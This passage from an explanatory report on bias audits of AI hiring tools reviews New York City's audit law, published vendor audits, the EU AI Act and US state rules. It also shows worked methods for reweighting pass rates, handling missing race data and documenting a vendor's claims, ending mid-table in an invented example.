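In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all had published something. The review therefore provides little information about employers that publish nothing.

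The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had found. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that posts no audit seems unlikely to be fined unless somebody complains.

### Three published summaries

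Few audits let a job seeker judge whether the people counted resemble the applicants for a particular job. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Three examples show how much the summaries differ:

| | HireVue, posted by Pfizer | Eightfold | PwC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of data | Several employers | Not given by employer | PwC's own applications |
| Job type | Interns and new graduates | Not given | Not given |
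| Region | Nationwide | Not given | Not given |
| Period | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Race known | About 28,400 in the communication test | 16.2 million applications | 83,358 applications |
| Race unknown | 721 in the communication test | 60.3 million applications | Not given separately |

The first summary, DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), is the most informative. DCI calculated the ratios separately for each employer's use of the assessment and then averaged them, because jobs and applicant pools vary too much to merge. Such an average can hide a low ratio, as it can in pymetrics' own study. Because DCI averages the logarithms, ratios of 0.6 at one employer and 1.2 at another would average 0.85.

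DCI also left a group out of an employer's analysis unless at least three of its members passed and at least three failed. If 40 Black applicants took the test and only two passed, DCI would exclude them. This rule keeps unstable ratios out of the average, but it can also remove some of the lowest ones.

The Eightfold summary has far more data, but it is hard to follow. BABL AI lists 53.2 million applications with unknown sex, 60.3 million with unknown race, and 50.9 million with at least one of the two unknown. The third count cannot be smaller than either of the first two, so it may be the number with both unknown. The summary gives the ratio for men as 0.932, but dividing its rate for men (59.9%) by its rate for women (62.4%) gives 0.96.

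The scoring rates are even odder. About two-thirds of the applications with known race scored above the median, but no more than half of a sample can score above its own median. BABL AI may have counted scores equal to the median as above it. Otherwise, the median must come from all the applications. In that case, at most 46% of those with unknown race scored above it, and the applicants the audit counted did much better than those it left out. The trading firm Jump Trading has posted BABL AI's audit of the same model, with the same date, on its website.

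The accounting firm PwC (2026) used its own applications, which should resemble its future ones more closely than a pool would. It calls them "historic data" and says it had not yet deployed the tool. By the city's definition they are test data, because PwC did not collect them while using the tool. PwC does not say whether the tool scored these old applications or whether the pass rates come from its earlier hiring process. If they come from the earlier process, they don't measure the tool's effects.

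PwC's lowest ratio is 0.81, for Asian applicants, who submitted half of the applications with known race. Because most applicants passed, the relative gap is larger in rejection rates, as with the low pass marks discussed earlier. PwC's figures imply that 30% of Asian applicants failed, compared with 14% of White applicants.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software for selecting or evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of its intended purpose, and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom employers will use it. As far as the purpose requires, the vendor must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting. Vendors must look for possible biases in their data, and in limited circumstances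 may use sensitive data such as race to do so. (The Act's "validation data" are the data for tuning a model, not a validation sample as in employment testing.)

The EU AI Act requires data to suit the setting where a system will be used, which is much closer than anything in the New York rules to requiring that the sample resemble the applicants. A vendor that tested a video interview only on American graduates would have difficulty showing that its data suit warehouse applicants in Spain. Under Article 42, a vendor that trains and tests its system on data from the setting where it will be used is presumed to meet this requirement.

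However, the vendor defines the intended purpose, and the Act sets no threshold for "sufficiently representative". A vendor can describe its product broadly, as a screen for office jobs across Europe, and show a similarly broad data set. That data may suit the stated purpose but include hardly any applicants like those of a particular employer. The Act also does not require the vendor to publish each group's pass rate, so job seekers will learn less from it than from New York's law.

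Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date holds only if no such amendment took effect in time, so a vendor has to check the dates in the current version of Article 113.

### US states

Under California civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations do not require testing. An employer that relied on a five-year-old pooled audit would have weaker evidence than one that had recently tested the tool on its own applicants.

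Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for race and other protected characteristics. The amendment does not require an audit. Under an older Illinois law on video interviews, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis to choose applicants for in-person interviews must report to the state every year the race and ethnicity of those chosen, those not chosen, and those hired. These figures describe the employer's own applicants, but few employers are likely to admit that software alone makes the decision.

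New Jersey's disparate impact rules, adopted in December 2025, also apply to automated hiring tools but do not require employers to audit them. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, but its legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and proposals to rewrite the law followed, so the original version is not a reliable guide for employers there.

### The case for pooled audits

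Many employers have too few applicants to audit their own data reliably. In the department's example with 168 applicants, 16 of the 32 Black applicants pass and their ratio is 0.78, but it would be 0.83 if one more had passed. An employer that published this ratio every year might appear to discriminate one year and not the next, even though its hiring had not changed. Pooling data from several employers makes the estimate more stable. It is also the only way for an employer that has never used a tool to see how real applicants have fared on it.

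These are good reasons to publish a pooled ratio, but not to publish only that. The hospital in the example has to give its records to the auditor before it can rely on the pool, so the auditor could add the hospital's own row to the table with little extra work. Large employers could report a ratio for each position with enough applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the pymetrics data. The Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies are now withdrawing, also call for checking each job separately.

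The stronger objection to position-level figures is that they would discourage employers from publishing at all. A ratio of 0.70 for one job at one company is much more useful to someone suing that company than a ratio of 0.95 across all of a vendor's clients. *Null Compliance* already describes employers' fear of such lawsuits as a likely reason for missing audits. As long as employers decide whether the law covers their tools, a stricter rule on data could produce more informative audits from fewer employers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. The agency could then see who had an audit, but an employer could still avoid one by deciding that its tool was not covered.

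## Checking a sample against the applicants and adjusting for differences

An employer that has only a vendor's figures, or a pooled audit, can often estimate the impact ratio for its own applicants. It needs the vendor's pass rates broken down by whatever distinguishes the two sets of people, such as education, and counts of its own applicants in the same categories. The result is a forecast, which the employer then has to compare with what happens to real applicants. An employer or auditor could work in this order:

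1. Define the job, the hiring area and the stage at which candidates will take the test.
2. Count recent candidates at that stage by race and sex and, within each group, by job, region, education, experience and language.
3. Get the same counts for the vendor's sample and compare them.
4. Check that the sample includes enough people from each group in every category where there are applicants.
5. Recalculate each group's pass rate with the applicants' mix, at the employer's own pass mark.
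6. Compare the forecast with the actual pass rates after launch.

### Which applicants, at which stage

One job can have several applicant populations, because each screen removes some people. In the earlier example of a degree rule, the test had an impact ratio of 0.76 when everyone took it and 1.00 when only degree holders did. An employer that puts a test after a résumé screen should count the people who get past the screen, and also everyone who applied, because the screen may have adverse impact of its own. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that one stage can have a disparate impact on a group even if the whole process favours that group, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*.

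The ratio can vary greatly between hiring stages. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search a database of candidates and send shortlists to employers. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Staff shortlisted candidates from other EU countries at 56% of the rate for Spanish candidates, but forwarded them to employers at 39% of the Spanish rate. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but for full-time jobs staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76.

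An employer hiring for a new job has no earlier applicants to count, so it may have to start from labor force statistics. These are more useful for finding missing groups than for predicting who will apply. Galdón-Clavell found nobody aged 55 or over in the Barcelona records, although that age group is 15.6% of the city's labor force. Older people may not have registered, staff or employers may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The audit could not establish which of these happened.

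### Comparing the sample with the applicants

A sample can match the applicants on each characteristic separately and still be badly wrong on combinations of them. Overall, the share of women among Barcelona's candidates was within four percentage points of their share of the labor force, but it was 26 points too low in real estate and architecture and 22.6 points too high in logistics.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, offer a way to put a number on such mismatches. Take the difference between the sample's share and the population's share in each category, ignoring minus signs. Add up the differences, halve the total and subtract it from 1:

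score = 1 − ½ × sum of |sample share − population share|

A score of 1 is a perfect match. If 80% of a vendor's White test-takers have degrees and 40% of the employer's White applicants do, the sample's score for White people is 0.60, because 40% of the White test-takers would have to move from the degree category to the no-degree category to match the applicants. Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of a worldwide survey, each with about 1,000 people. The survey scored 0.99 on gender alone, but 0.34 on country, gender and age combined.

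Their guidelines treat 0.60 as the line between a moderate and a good match. That label is not much use here because a mismatch matters only if the categories pass at different rates. If people with and without degrees passed equally often within each group, the sample's surplus of graduates would not matter. The employer should therefore look first at the characteristics most likely to affect scores, and calculate the match separately for each racial group and sex.

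The mix of groups can also show that a sample comes from the wrong place. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the racial breakdowns in some audits published under New York City's law suggest the people counted were not from the city.

An employer or vendor that can still choose whom to test can either mirror one population or cover every kind of person. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) compared the two approaches on census data. In 41 of the 50 other places tested, models trained on Californians chosen for coverage predicted better than models trained on a sample that mirrored California, by about 4% on average. The paper measured prediction error, but the argument for coverage is stronger for pass rates, because a vendor with many clients cannot mirror all their applicants at once. With enough people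 in every category, it can recalculate its adverse impact ratio for each client.

### Reweighting the pass rates

Suppose a vendor's test passes 70% of White and 63% of Black people with degrees, and 50% of White and 35% of Black people without them. In the vendor's sample, 80% of each racial group have degrees. Among the employer's applicants, 40% of White people and 25% of Black people do.

| | White, degree | White, no degree | Black, degree | Black, no degree |
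| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 70% | 50% | 63% | 35% |
| Share of group in the sample | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Share of group among applicants | 40% | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| Weight (applicant share / sample share) | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 3.75 |

The vendor's own figures are:

White: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Black: 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 35% = 57.4%

Impact ratio: 57.4 / 66 = 0.87

With the applicants' mix, the same pass rates give:

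White: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%

Black: 0.25 × 63% + 0.75 × 35% = 42%

Impact ratio: 42 / 58 = 0.72

The ratio falls partly because fewer applicants of both races have degrees, and the test has a larger gap among people without them. If 40% of both groups had degrees, the ratio would be 0.80. The rest of the fall occurs because Black applicants are less likely than White applicants to have a degree.

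A vendor with individual records can get the same result by giving each person the weight in the last row, so that a White test-taker without a degree counts as three people and one with a degree counts as half a person. Weighting individuals makes it easier to add characteristics, but the number of categories grows quickly. Two levels of education, five regions and three levels of experience make 30 categories for each racial group, and a sample of 10,000 spread over five groups would average about 67 people per category.

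Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the vendor tested 1,000 people from each group, and only 200 of the Black test-takers have no degree. After weighting, those 200 people determine most of the Black pass rate. Hadfield and Konya measure the loss of precision with a standard formula, which divides the number of people by the sum of (population share² / sample share). This gives an effective sample size of about 500 for the White test-takers and about 350 for the Black test-takers. The 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 0.93 for the vendor's ratio and 0.63 to 0.83 for the reweighted ratio. The employer should expect a ratio below 0.8 but can't be sure of it. The best remedy is for the vendor to test more people without degrees.

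### When the pass rates do not carry over

Reweighting assumes that each category's pass rate will be the same among the applicants as in the sample, but the applicants may differ in ways that nobody recorded. For example, the vendor's test-takers without degrees might be experienced office workers, while the employer's applicants without degrees are school leavers.

The employer can calculate how much such a difference would matter. If 30% of its Black applicants without degrees pass, instead of 35%, the ratio is 0.66. The ratio would reach 0.8 if about 41% of them passed. A vendor with several clients can test the assumption directly by using one client's pass rates by category to forecast another client's ratio.

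*Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), a study from outside testing, surveyed French job seekers. The researchers had invited too many people who had only recently started looking for work, and women, older people and those with higher qualifications were more likely to take part. One set of weights corrected for who was invited and another for who chose to take part. The weighted respondents matched the invited group on the recorded characteristics, but weighting could not show whether they matched on unrecorded ones.

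Weighting cannot correct for a category that has no one in the sample. If the vendor had tested no Black people without degrees, it would have no pass rate for three-quarters of the employer's Black applicants. The overall pass rate for Black applicants could then be anything from 16% to 91%. The vendor could honestly report a ratio of 0.90 for degree holders, but it would have to say that this ratio covers only a quarter of the Black applicants.

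Samples of current employees usually differ from the applicants. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) weighted shortlisted candidates to represent everyone who had applied, giving more weight to those who had been unlikely to be shortlisted. The method requires some randomness in the selection. If an employer hired strictly by test score, its staff will include no low scorers to weight.

Changing the pass mark changes every pass rate in the table. Suppose scores in each category follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation, and the employer sets its pass mark half a standard deviation above the vendor's. The White pass rates fall to 51% and 31%, and the Black pass rates fall to 43% and 19%. With the applicants' mix of categories, the ratio is 0.64. The employer should therefore ask for pass rates at its own mark before reweighting them.

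### Experiments on changed populations

Computer scientists have similarly asked whether a model that treats groups alike on the data used to build it will still do so in a different population. That seems to depend on how the two populations differ.

The impact ratio does not depend on how large each group is. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give an example in which a model passes 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall pass rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the impact ratio stays at 0.5. They also trained models on Californian census data to predict who has a high income, and ran them in 11 other states. Two existing methods for narrowing the gap between groups passed fewer people than intended in states with a larger share of White residents.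 The researchers' own method, designed for changes in group size, stayed closest to its target. It still varied somewhat, which they attribute to other differences between the states.

The ratio of the groups' pass rates depends on the makeup of each group. Suppose a test passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, whatever their group. If half of each group is qualified, both groups pass at 50% and the ratio is 1. If 60% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's are qualified, the pass rates are 56% and 44%, and the ratio is 0.79. In both cases, equally qualified people have the same chance of passing.

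Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved a general version of this result. A model that can tell qualified people from unqualified ones to any degree cannot give two groups equal pass rates in two such populations, except by coincidence. In their simulations, the gap in pass rates grew from near zero to more than 20 percentage points as the populations became more different, while the gap in error rates stayed at about three points. A vendor could therefore have good reason to expect equal error rates to carry over to a new employer even when equal pass rates do not. The proof assumes, as reweighting does, that qualified people in a group score the same everywhere. The researchers propose setting a separate pass mark for each group, which US employers are not allowed to do with test scores.

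Two studies simulated hiring, with different results. In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment* (2025), most jobs were full-time and a model ranked artificial candidates partly on the hours they wanted. As more women preferred part-time work, their results fell further behind men's. Men's and women's results stayed equal only if the model gave no weight to hours. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) trained a hiring program on a simulated Belgian population and on two skewed versions of it. The gap between men and women hardly changed, possibly because the skewed versions altered the sizes of groups more than the link between sex and suitability.

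The threshold for calling a gap suspicious may not carry over between populations either. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities in which they knew whether each system was fair. Their audit was meant to flag 5% of fair systems by mistake, but it flagged up to 21.0% when it used a threshold borrowed from another population. Recalculating the threshold for each population brought that rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then caught 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4%. Their measure compares pairs of similar people, so the exact figures do not apply to impact ratios. But a vendor makes the same kind of mistake when it dismisses a gap because gaps of that size are common in its reference set.

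### Reweighting is different from controlling for education

The four-fifths rule applies to the ratio the employer should expect among its applicants, which is 0.72 in the worked example. Reweighting gives this ratio because it keeps each group's own share of degree holders. An analyst could instead control for education by comparing Black and White applicants with the same schooling. Giving both groups the White applicants' 40% share of degree holders makes the ratio 0.80.

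Controlling for a variable can make a disparity disappear completely. Under the diploma rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, people with the same schooling always got the same result. An analysis that controlled for schooling would therefore find no racial gap, although a much smaller share of Black men than of White men in the state had a diploma. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

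Jung and colleagues propose another way to find unjustified disparities. They first estimate each person's expected outcome, such as job productivity, from all the available information. They then compare the decisions made about people from different groups who have the same expected outcome, so education counts only as far as it predicts performance. Finally, they calculate how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion.

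A study of 2.2 million police stops in New York looked at whether officers frisked someone and whether that person had a weapon. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people 13 to 14 percentage points more often than White people. Controlling for everything on the police forms reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points, but among people who were equally likely to have a weapon, it was about 15 points. Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, the gap was more than 7.5 points.

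The method would be harder to use in hiring, because an employer can observe the performance only of people it hired. It also addresses a later legal question, whether differences in expected performance justify a disparity. An employer needs the unadjusted ratio first, because controlling for education too early could lead it to conclude that there is no disparity to justify.

### Applicants who do not state their race or sex

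All these calculations require data on which group each applicant belongs to. In Barcelona, 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender. Data can be missing because nobody asked, as at some pymetrics clients, or because applicants declined to answer. A reviewer should distinguish these cases because the remedies differ. The law firm Littler notes that the Uniform Guidelines at least permit employers to collect and regularly analyse such data. The EEOC treats answering as voluntary and wants employers to keep the form separate from the application and tell applicants that the answers are for record-keeping and will not affect the decision.

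People who decline to answer may differ from those who do. *Adults' willingness to report sexual orientation and gender identity* looked at about 41,700 new users of a US health app in late 2022. The gender identity question went unanswered by 10.6% of Asian users, 17.6% of Black users and 27.4% of American Indian or Alaska Native users. Older people also skipped it more often. Job applicants may behave differently, and the internal pymetrics study mentioned earlier found no sign that answering depended on race or sex. An employer should still compare the pass rates of people who answered and people who did not.

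It can then calculate best and worst cases for the missing answers, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits, and add narrower assumptions. Suppose an employer has 1,000 White applicants, of whom 580 pass, and 400 Black applicants, of whom 168 pass. Another 300 did not state their race, and 150 of them pass. To keep the example simple, all 300 are either Black or White.

| Assumption about the 300 | Black pass rate | White pass rate | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
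| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 42.0% | 58.0% | 0.72 |
| Those who failed are Black, those who passed are White | 30.5% | 63.5% | 0.48 |
| Those who passed are Black, those who failed are White | 57.8% | 50.4% | White applicants have the lower rate |
| Same racial mix as the rest; 32% of the Black applicants among them pass | 40.2% | 57.9% | 0.70 |
| Same racial mix as the rest; 52% of the Black applicants among them pass | 43.8% | 56.4% | 0.78 |

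The second and third rows are the worst and best cases. They need no assumptions, but the range between them rules out almost nothing. The last two rows assume that the people who did not answer have the same racial mix as those who did, and that the pass rate among Black people who did not answer is within ten points of the known Black pass rate. Under these assumptions, the ratio stays below 0.8. An auditor should publish both ranges so readers can see how much the result depends on the assumptions.

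Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found that missing data can also be blamed too much for changes in an audit's recommendation. The audits compared several ways of reducing a model's disparities and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. However, Tomar always used complete labels to measure the disparities, so the result does not show that an employer can calculate pass rates reliably without them.

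#### Estimating race from names and addresses

Analysts sometimes estimate an applicant's race from their surname and neighbourhood, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose that, counting only Black and White people, 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black, as are 50% of people in the applicant's neighbourhood and 15% of people in the country. For each race, the method multiplies the surname share by the neighbourhood share and divides by the national share. This gives 0.4 × 0.50 / 0.15 = 1.33 for Black and 0.6 × 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.35 for White. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.35), or 79%. When calculating pass rates, analysts then count the applicant as 0.79 of a Black person and 0.21 of a White person.

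The errors do not cancel out. Counting some White applicants as partly Black, and the reverse, hides part of the gap between the two groups. But if people from mostly Black neighbourhoods pass less often whatever their race, as at the retailer with 1,363 stores, White applicants from those neighbourhoods pull down the estimated Black pass rate, which can make the gap look too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how this second kind of error arises when lenders use the method. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that stand-ins for race generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity and at best give a range of possible values.

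This kind of estimate can supplement the worst and best cases in an internal check. It is for measuring groups, and an employer should not record a guessed race or sex for any individual. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes the same distinction for gender. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City does not accept inferred data in its bias audits.

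### Monitoring after launch

A forecast of adverse impact can go out of date even if the test stays the same. In Barcelona, the gap between the rates at which staff shortlisted men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no record of any deliberate change to the system. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink a gap measured in points. But the figures imply that the impact ratio also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9, so an audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

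Galdón-Clavell, whose organisation Eticas conducts such audits, argues for continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch, with a deadline of 2 December 2027 under amendments agreed in May 2026. However, employers hold much of the necessary data, so vendors will depend on them for it.

The Uniform Guidelines and New York City both call for yearly reviews. A large employer could instead review a job each time it has enough new applicants to be likely to detect a gap in pass rates. If 58% of White applicants pass and another group's true pass rate is 0.8 times that, the employer needs about 290 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant gap. If only 15% of White applicants pass and the ratio is the same, it needs about 2,000 from each group. Checking more often mostly produces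 false alarms. An employer that tests each month's new applicants separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the groups' true pass rates are equal.

A low ratio alone is therefore a poor trigger for changing a test. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) applied two rules to 38 real audits. A rule based only on the size of the gap called for a fix in 32 of them. When the strength of the evidence counted as well, 8 needed an immediate fix, and most of the rest moved to collecting more data. An employer could sort its own results in a similar way:

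| What the employer sees | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Ratio below 0.8, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Review the test and the pass mark now |
| Ratio below 0.8, but chance could explain it | Add the next round of applicants and check again |
| Ratio further from the forecast than chance would explain | Look for differences that the categories missed |
| Applicants' education, region or language mix changes | Reweight again with the new mix |
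| New version of the test, pass mark, stage or recruitment source | Start a new count and make a new forecast |
| More applicants decline to state their race or sex | Check the form and recalculate the worst and best cases |

The employer should settle these rules before it sees any results. Jafta and colleagues require the same of auditors, because someone who chooses the standard after seeing the results can adjust it to reach any verdict.

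An employer with 40 Black applicants per round would need about seven rounds to reach 290, which could take years. In the meantime, it can ask the vendor for updated pass rates by category from clients hiring for similar jobs, and reweight those rates to match its own applicants after every round.

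## What a vendor should document

An employer can adjust a vendor's pass rates to its own applicants only if the vendor supplies those rates by group and category, along with the pass mark and the dates of testing. Few vendors publish all of this. Existing rules and standards cover most of these items, but usually for studies of whether a test predicts job performance, so a vendor can follow them and still disclose very little about the people whose results it used to calculate its impact ratio.

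### What vendors disclose

For their 2019 review, Raghavan and colleagues narrowed a list of 322 recruiting companies to the 18 vendors described earlier. They followed every internal link on the vendors' websites, read the white papers and watched the webinars. They did not ask for sales demonstrations, so some vendors may have told clients more than they told the public. Only seven of the 18 discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own tests. The vendors generally did not explain on their websites how they had chosen the people in their validation data.

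Koru, whose test measured seven traits such as "grit", wrote that the test had shown no bias against women or minority respondents "in all panels since 2015". Readers cannot tell from that sentence whether the panel members were applicants, employees or paid volunteers, how many took part, or what the pass mark was. Good&Co published much more, including validation studies of its personality questionnaire and a detailed comparison of scores across demographic groups. It published nothing similar for the algorithms that recommended candidates by "culture fit".

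The only newer review of hiring vendors' public statements seems to be a 2020 study by Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues. According to Galdón-Clavell, it also found gaps between vendors' claims about discrimination and the evidence they gave.

The closest recent evidence comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which audited vendors of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors interviewed staff and read internal documents. The ICO reports in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that vendors usually checked for adverse impact, in many cases with the four-fifths rule as a minimum. But some vendors had not made sure that their data represented the relevant population, and several had guessed candidates' ethnicity and gender, often from their names. The ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring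 bias. One vendor had not tested its search tool for bias itself and relied on an outside organisation's test that used only artificial data, which it could truthfully have advertised as an independent test for adverse impact.

Giving vendors a form does not guarantee useful answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 forms completed by vendors that sell AI systems to US state and local governments, mostly for purposes other than hiring. The form has 23 open questions. On training data, 22 of the 39 vendors received the lowest of three scores, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure. Answers about the product's purpose were better, and 16 vendors received the top score for them.

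In interviews, vendors described the form partly as a way to attract customers, and worried that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. A question that needs a number or a date may be harder to answer with a slogan, though the researchers leave it to future work to compare open questions with the specific figures New York City requires.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, finds the same weaknesses in what the industry publishes. Companies choose which results to publicise, don't disclose how many people their percentages are based on, and rarely have fairness evaluated independently.

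### Documentation rules already in force

The most detailed list of what to document is in section 15 of the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind. It covers the records an employer should have when both a selection process and a test within it have adverse impact. The agencies marked some items "essential". Under the Code of Federal Regulations text, a report without them is incomplete unless the employer shows that obtaining the information was beyond its control or that the information was irrelevant to the study.

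A report on a criterion study must include essential items such as the study's dates and locations, how the researchers chose the sample, its composition by race and sex, and the size of each group. It must also give the average and spread of each group's scores and explain how the employer set any pass mark. A comparison of the sample with the relevant labor market is desirable but not essential, as are details of the sample's education, age and length of service. A report could therefore include every essential item without mentioning that everyone in the sample had a degree.

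The employer should also keep a record for each person in the study that includes test score, job performance, age, sex, race and experience, but not name or social security number. An analyst could use these records to recalculate the pass rates at any pass mark.

Employers have these duties even when they buy the test. Under section 7A, publishers have a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, but employers should confirm before buying that the vendor has the necessary information and will provide it. Employers with 100 or fewer staff can keep simpler records, mainly counts of applicants and hires by sex and race and a list of the selection procedures.

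The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* has a chapter on test manuals and other supporting documents. A developer should describe the test's intended population, the people it tested to set any norms and the years it tested them. It should also warn against foreseeable misuse and update the documents after a substantial change to the test. SIOP's 2023 recommendations call for a record of the steps and decisions in developing and scoring an AI-based test, so that an auditor can check them.

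Under the EU AI Act, a vendor of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that includes the origin and main characteristics of its data and the system's accuracy for specific groups. Regulators can demand this documentation, but job applicants cannot. Employers receive instructions for use, which need to cover performance for particular groups only where appropriate. Some organisations have adopted a "wait and see" approach because of proposals to amend the Act, according to *AI in recruitment the ICO's wake up call for vendors* (2026) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

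A vendor could document its reference set with a datasheet and its test with a model card, two forms from machine-learning research. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, proposes a datasheet that describes who or what is in a data set and how its makers collected it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes a model card that describes a model's intended uses and reports its results separately for different groups.

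### What to put in the document

The table combines these sources into one list for a claim about pass rates. The last column gives the closest existing rule.

| What to state | Why a buyer needs it | Closest existing rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates of testing and version of the test | An old result may describe different questions, a different model or a different labor market | Section 15B: dates and form of the test essential |
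| Whether the people were applicants, employees or volunteers, or the records were artificial | The gap between groups can differ in each case | Section 15B: how the sample was chosen, essential |
| Earlier steps in the hiring process | A degree rule or résumé screen changes who takes the test | Section 15B: existing procedures, desirable |
| Jobs and regions | The gap varies between jobs, and few studies cover regions | Section 15B: jobs and locations essential |
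| Language, education and experience | The buyer can reweight the pass rates | Section 15B: education and length of service desirable |
| Number tested and number passed, by race, by sex and by both together | The buyer can calculate the ratio, its uncertainty and d | New York City: pass rates for each group |
| How the vendor learned race and sex, and the number and pass rate of people for whom they are unknown | Guesses distort the gap, and missing people can move the ratio | New York City: number unknown |
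| Exclusions, with reasons | Leaving out small groups or unfinished tests can raise the ratio | New York City: explanation for groups below 2% |
| Pass mark | The ratio usually falls as the mark rises | Section 15B: essential |
| Pooled ratio and the results for each position, with confidence intervals | A pooled ratio can hide low ones | Section 15B: reason for grouping jobs, essential |
| Populations for which the vendor has no support | A buyer may otherwise assume that the claim covers its applicants | *Standards*: warnings against misuse |
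| A person to contact | The buyer may need another breakdown | Section 15B: essential |

Section 15B covers criterion studies, so for pass rates it is only a model.

Excluding applicants who don't finish a test can change the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 Black applicants start a long test, 800 finish and 480 pass. The pass rate is 60% of those who finished and 48% of those who started. If nearly all White applicants finish and 60% pass, the impact ratio is about 1.0 among those who finished and 0.8 among those who started. Federal agencies would count only those who finished, but a buyer should know that one group quits more often, since the length of the test may be the reason.

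A vendor that can supply only part of the list should start with the number tested and the number passed, for each group in each job. The buyer can then work out most of the statistics itself.

### A bare claim and a documented one

The two claims below describe the same imaginary test. **All the figures are invented.**

*Bare claim:* Our assessment has no adverse impact.

A vendor could write, "Between January and June 2026, version 4.2 of our assessment passed 55% of Black and 62% of White applicants for customer-service agent jobs at nine employers in Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania. The impact ratio was 0.89 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.92). We do not make this claim for team leader jobs, where the ratio was 0.55, or for applicants in other states."

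A sheet with the details would accompany the second claim:

| Item | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| People | 18,000 applicants to 24 positions (20 for agents, four for team leaders) |
| Stage | Straight after the application form, with no degree requirement |
| Language | English only |
| Education | 34% of White, 26% of Black and 24% of Hispanic applicants have a degree; an annex gives pass rates with and without one |
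| Race and sex | Optional survey; race unknown for 5,000 people, of whom 55% passed |
| Left out of the ratios | People of unknown race, 500 people in smaller racial groups, and another 700 who did not finish the test |
| Pass mark | 60 out of 100 at every employer |
| Agent positions, Black applicants | 16 of the 20 had at least 30 Black applicants. Ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.08. Two were below 0.8, neither significantly after correction for multiple tests |
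| Not supported | Team leader jobs, other occupations, other states, tests in Spanish, higher pass marks |

| Job | Group | Tested | Passed | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
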